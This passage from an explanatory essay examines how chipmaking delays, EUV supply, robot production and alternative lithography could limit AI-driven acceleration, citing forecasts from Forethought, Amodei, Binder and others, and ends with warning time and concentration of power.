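| Partial chip run | 1 week | 6 weeks |
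| Full chip run | 10 weeks | 60 weeks |

Robots would help a chip factory less than they helped the A-Lab, because machines already carry and process the wafers around the clock. Continuous measurement could help with a single step, such as growing a film, if a sensor can monitor that step in real time, but it cannot determine the yield of a process before its later steps have run.

An algorithm with a high acceleration factor might even slow a chipmaker down. In the earlier example, random choices need 60 experiments and an algorithm needs ten. Random choices don't depend on earlier results, so a factory could run all 60 wafers together and finish in ten weeks. If the algorithm waits for each result before choosing the next experiment, it takes 100 weeks. Choosing five experiments at a time would cut that to 20 weeks, if ten experiments were still enough.

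The search for new chip materials is closer to what automated laboratories already do, but making and testing the materials is still a bottleneck. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests whether AI models can find electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which would help to cool stacked chips. All seven models tested found candidates that looked promising in calculations, averaging between 1.3 and 4 per run. Only one candidate, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible recipe. The company is trying to make the materials in its own laboratory. Newer models may suggest better recipes, but someone will still have to make the materials and test them in a chip process.

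Screening more materials doesn't by itself reduce the number of full runs needed for each success. Suppose one material in 1,000 would work in a finished chip, and a quick laboratory test passes every good material and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 materials, about 11 pass and one of them works. If robots test 100 times as many, about 1,100 pass and 100 work, so the chipmaker still needs about 11 full runs for each success. If the test passed only 0.1% of the bad materials, the chipmaker would need about two.

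## Forecasts and the arguments for getting round the physical limits

Forecasters who agree that chips are slow to make still disagree about how much this will hold AI back. Some expect AI to advance a long way before it needs new chips, or to find faster ways of making them. Others think physical processes will limit how fast AI improves, however capable it becomes. Forethought's forecast is unusual in giving separate odds for each of the three loops.

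### Forethought's odds and ceilings

Forethought asks whether progress would keep speeding up once AI did all the work in a loop. The last column shows how much each combination of loops could multiply effective compute, which counts better software as extra computing power.

| Work that AI has automated | Chance of acceleration | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | 10¹² |
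| Software and chip technology | about 75% | 10¹⁸ |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | about 90% | 10²³ |

The odds that a loop accelerates depend on whether doubling the effort put into it more than doubles its output. For software, Forethought's best estimate is 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of thinking, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the odds are roughly even. It puts the odds for the chip technology loop by itself at 65%, based on the history of Moore's law. The 80% estimate for chip production rests on a simpler argument that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in robot design raises the return above one. Scarcer raw materials would lower the return, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

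If the doubts about software and chip technology were unrelated, the chance that at least one loop was strong enough would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.35, or about 83%. Two weak loops might also be strong enough together. Forethought's lower figure of 75% suggests it expects the loops to fail for some of the same reasons.

These odds don't specify the timing of acceleration, and they exclude the effects of regulation and conflict, so Forethought's overall odds are lower. In Forethought's "gradual" scenario, all three loops are needed, and progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 because of the delays.

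In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) derive the ceiling on software progress by comparing AI training with human learning. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ calculations in a lifetime of learning, and guess that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, which would make it 100,000 times less efficient than the brain. Matching the brain would therefore be a gain of five factors of ten. A better learner than a human should be possible, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to fit their brains to the body. That adds another 4 to 12 factors of ten. The midpoint of the total is 13, though Forethought's main paper uses 12.

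The ceiling on chips' energy efficiency comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing needs to erase a bit. One joule is enough for at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures, and a simple calculation needs about ten, so a perfect chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule. Today's chips do about 10¹³, so efficiency could improve by roughly six orders of magnitude. Improving it by more than about two would require a new kind of hardware.

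Energy is the limit on chip production. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity when Davidson and colleagues wrote. That share could perhaps rise 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could multiply total energy use 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow 300,000 times as many chips. Solar power in space could allow a further billion-fold increase.

AI could take decades to reach a high ceiling. The number of EUV machines in use is on course to grow by about 23% a year, and at that rate a 300,000-fold increase would take 61 years.

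Forethought also describes two faster scenarios. In the "bumpy" one, software improves about 1,000-fold in a burst and then slows down, so further AI progress has to wait for chips and factories. In the "rapid" one, software improves at least a million-fold within months, and AI finds ways to shorten the delays in chipmaking before its progress slows.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines millions of AIs that are smarter than Nobel prizewinners and work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He lists five things that would still limit them: the speed of the physical world, including hardware; a possible lack of data; systems too chaotic to predict; constraints imposed by people and laws; and the laws of physics. In a footnote, he says AI will probably help create better AI, but that this will matter less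 than people might imagine, because other limits will reduce the value of extra intelligence.

Amodei expects AI to eventually work around many of these limits. Particle physicists, for example, lack the data to choose between their theories. A superintelligent AI might do little better with the same data, but it could help build a bigger accelerator. One critic in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can rule out ways to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. Amodei also expects the bottlenecks to ease, so the two disagree mostly about how soon that will happen.

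In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to spread more slowly, over decades. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, illustrates the slow spread with figures from OpenAI. Fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7% of its paying users, had been using its reasoning models on a given day.

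Those figures are weak evidence about chipmaking. ChatGPT users may not know or care which model they have, whereas a chipmaker that raises its yield by a few percentage points earns a great deal of money. But chipmakers can also be slow to adopt new tools. TSMC, for example, has been reluctant to buy high-aperture EUV machines.

An engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States gives a more specific forecast in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. The engineer defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. Over the next two or three years, it would raise annual growth in advanced chipmaking capacity from 14% to about 17 or 18%, even with capable humanoid robots. After three years, capacity would have grown by as much as 65%, instead of 48%.

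The engineer calls this estimate a guess based on experience. It covers only the number of chips, not improvements in their design. The engineer would reconsider if AGI helped ASML raise its output from 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. That is a high threshold but not an unreasonable one, since ASML already plans to reach about 110 in 2028 without AGI.

Another argument for slow progress comes from computer chess. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, pointed out in a 2018 post that chess ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for 30 years, although computers and chess programs had improved exponentially. If designing AI is similar, each improvement in the designer would help less than the last, and there would be no explosion. But the comparison depends on how ability is measured. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64%, and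 each further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. Steadily rising ratings therefore mean exponentially rising odds, and it is unclear which scale better matches the ability to do research.

In the best-known dispute about the speed of self-improvement, the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson argued that progress comes from many small innovations spread across many firms, which learn from and trade with one another, so no project would get far ahead. Even so, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* lists a 2001 paper of his among those that predict very fast growth after full automation.

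Hanson's picture fits chipmaking well, since even ASML relies on about 200 main suppliers for its EUV machines. It fits software less well, because one company can own the model, the code and the computers it needs.

### Surveys and revised forecasts

80,000 Hours reports that experts give the intelligence explosion argument a 40–60% chance of being broadly correct, but see only a 10% chance that AI will become vastly more capable than humans within two years of AGI. These answers are consistent if experts expect an explosion to take longer than two years, but the figures don't show whether chips are the reason for the delay. Interviews can explore such reasons, but the samples are small. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites two earlier interview studies, of eight and five researchers.

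80,000 Hours divides forecasters into two camps. Those who expect a fast takeoff, many of them computer scientists, foresee a software explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, followed by an accelerating industrial explosion. The other camp, including many economists, expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. Both camps expect physical growth to speed up, and they disagree mainly about how far software can advance before that happens.

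Some forecasters have moved their dates later for reasons unrelated to factories. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

### Making do with existing chips

If software improves enough, AI companies may not need new chips for some time. In March 2025 Tom Davidson estimated that automated research would most likely fit three years' worth of AI progress into one year, and possibly as much as ten years' worth. The number of AIs that a given set of chips can run has been rising at least threefold a year. In an example from 80,000 Hours that starts with 10 million digital workers, three years of progress at that rate would increase the number to 270 million, while doubling the number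 of chips would increase it to only 20 million.

Even Forethought's "bumpy" scenario would be a big change, because a 1,000-fold gain from software is equivalent to about seven and a half years of growth in AI computing power at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year.

This route works only if researchers can find better algorithms without running ever larger experiments. If they can't, computing power becomes scarce again almost immediately. The elasticity estimates are too uncertain to rule that out.

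Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can quickly check the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

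Chipmaking could be one of the harder fields for such an AI to learn. Much of the data is in factories' private records, and some doesn't exist because nobody has run the wafers that would produce it. A software explosion might therefore produce AIs that are superb at AI research but still have a lot to learn about making chips.

### Robots that build factories

The next possibility is that robots build factories that make more robots, which build more factories. Forethought and others call this an industrial explosion. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast this could happen, assuming AI can do all human work but invents no new technology.

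Binder uses US government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Making aluminium, for example, takes electricity, ore and machining. Other tables record how much equipment each industry has. From these, Binder calculates how quickly the economy could grow if robots supplied the labour and it reinvested all its output. It would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half the output, the economy would double every 20 months.

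Today's economy grows much more slowly because new factories need workers, who can't be manufactured. Robots would remove that limit cheaply. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

Delays matter more as growth speeds up. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from Binder's more technical series, explains why with a simple model. Suppose each unit of equipment produces *a* units of new equipment a year, and new equipment starts work after a delay of *L* years. The growth rate *g* is then

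*g* = *a* × exp(−*gL*)

The last factor accounts for the delay, as in Burtsev's equation. Binder estimates that *a* is about 0.8 before adding delays. The table compares this with an economy whose equipment is twice as productive.

| Delay | Doubling time, *a* = 0.8 | Doubling time, *a* = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 11 months |
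| 3 years | 27 months | 19 months |

Without a delay, equipment that is twice as productive halves the doubling time. With a three-year delay, it cuts the doubling time by less than a third. Binder's later estimate of four to eight months therefore depends on short delays as well as cheaper equipment and production methods better suited to robots. Binder assumes that AI removes all regulatory delay and builds as fast as anyone has so far. Binder also leaves out waiting lists, which are a large part of today's problem with EUV machines.

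An average for the whole economy probably doesn't apply to advanced chips. In the discussion under *Part 1*, one reader calls chip production a plausible main bottleneck. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, so the economy could compensate for long lead times by building a larger chip industry. That works once the industry is large enough, but expanding it still depends on suppliers such as Zeiss. Binder grants that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector. EUV machines are a good candidate, because the tables don't list them separately.

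The first doubling would also be slower than later ones. Today's economy makes few robots and too few of the machines needed to build them, so Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

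Robots look easier to supply than EUV machines. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The main shortage would be precision reducers, the gears that convert a motor's fast spin into slower, stronger movement. Current reducer output is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and don't need clean rooms, so they can expand more easily than chipmakers.

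Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that people run the expansion, and they don't count robots building robots, so an industrial explosion could go faster. However, they find that the US government took four years to create a synthetic rubber industry in the Second World War, even with massive funding.

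Robots would add little to a finished fab, where machines already handle the wafers. The Samsung engineer expects them to raise output by perhaps less than 1%, by reducing waste and improving yield. Robots could help more with building fabs and making the equipment, if they can learn the skilled work done at firms such as Zeiss.

### Other ways to make chips

AI might also find a way of making chips that doesn't need EUV machines. Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned stamp into soft resist, so it needs neither EUV light nor the mirrors. Canon put such a machine on sale in 2023 and said it could print lines as narrow as 14 nm, close to the 13 nm that ASML specifies for its ordinary EUV machines. But the stamp touches the wafer, so a stray particle can damage the stamp and leave the same flaw in every later copy.

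X-rays have an even shorter wavelength than EUV light. In October 2025 the American start-up Substrate unveiled a lithography machine that gets its X-rays from a particle accelerator, and showed an image of features about 12 nm across. The image is impressive, but EUV took 29 years to get from printing fine lines in a laboratory to a product. Substrate may need much less time, because it can draw on decades of experience that the EUV pioneers lacked.

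Both methods replace only the printing step. A chipmaker would still have to deposit, etch and measure every layer with machines that are also in short supply, and adapt the rest of the process to the new technique. This route therefore depends on AI bringing a new technique into production much faster than engineers managed with EUV.

In *Nanosystems* (1992), Eric Drexler proposes replacing nearly the whole factory with molecule-sized machines that would build products by placing atoms or small groups of atoms in exact positions. Researchers can already do this on a very small scale. In 2022 Zyvex Labs introduced a system that uses the fine tip of a microscope to remove hydrogen atoms from silicon, drawing lines 0.77 nm wide.

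Speed is a severe problem. A square centimetre of silicon has about 7 × 10¹⁴ atoms on its surface. A tip handling one atom a second would need 22 million years to cover that area with a single layer of atoms, and a billion tips would need eight days.

Drexler proposes using vast numbers of tiny machines that could help build one another. Small machines also move shorter distances. In a comment under *Part 3*, an engineer estimates that an economy of self-copying machines a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks. But nobody has built a molecular factory that can copy itself, and the first one would have to come from today's much cruder tools. A superintelligent AI might find a way to get there, but there is no record of similar projects from which to estimate how long that would take.

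### Needing fewer experiments

Better reasoning could shorten chip development without new machines, by making many experiments unnecessary. Amodei finds some support for this in biology. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A few researchers also make many of the big discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Amodei thinks more talent could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold.

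For chips, how much AI could speed up development depends on how many experiments are needed to find an answer and how many to check it. Suppose a new node takes 13 full runs in a row, each lasting ten weeks and followed by two weeks of thinking, or three years in all. Ten of the runs are used to find a better process, and three to check yield and reliability. An AI that thinks instantly and needs only a tenth as many search runs would still need four runs in total. Those would take 40 weeks, making development about four times as fast. If the AI could also safely skip two of the checks, development would be nearly eight times as fast.

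The Samsung engineer doubts that AI could skip so much, partly because a change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350 in ways that models don't fully capture. A simulation that accurately predicted yield would change the engineer's mind.

### Warning time and power

The way progress happens affects how much warning the world gets and who is in control. The table combines Forethought's view of who would hold power with the signs outsiders might see.

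| Source of progress | Likely signs | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Few, mostly inside AI companies, perhaps only months ahead | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the US |
| Chip technology | New processes and trial production, months to years ahead | The same owners, with influence for chip firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
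| Chip production | Equipment orders and new fabs, years ahead | Many countries and industries, probably including China and the Gulf states |

A software explosion gives the least warning because companies use their newest models internally first. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research is done by AI and how fast their algorithms are improving. They warn that a state or company could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who feared this might act first.

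New factories are much harder to hide. The Samsung engineer argues that equipment orders and construction would give years of notice, which would allow time for safety research and new laws. But this warning is useful only if AI needs the factories before it becomes dangerous.

Slow physical work can also make some dangers worse. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and deliver it to each patient. A manufacturing bottleneck would therefore delay the defence more than the attack.

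If AI progress depends on chip technology, more countries can influence it, but a few companies could still have a great deal of power. A leading AI company would need TSMC and ASML for its next chips, and either firm, or its government, could cut off the supply. That power would last only until the AI company found another way to make chips or improved its software enough not to need new ones.

An industrial explosion would favour countries that can build quickly. Binder calculates that if economies double every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, including of weapons. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* covers whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial one, and whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. So power might become concentrated even if many countries take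 part at first.

Power could also become more concentrated within each country. Binder points out that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some influence over them. A government whose robots did the work and the fighting could ignore its people, as some rulers with large oil revenues already do.
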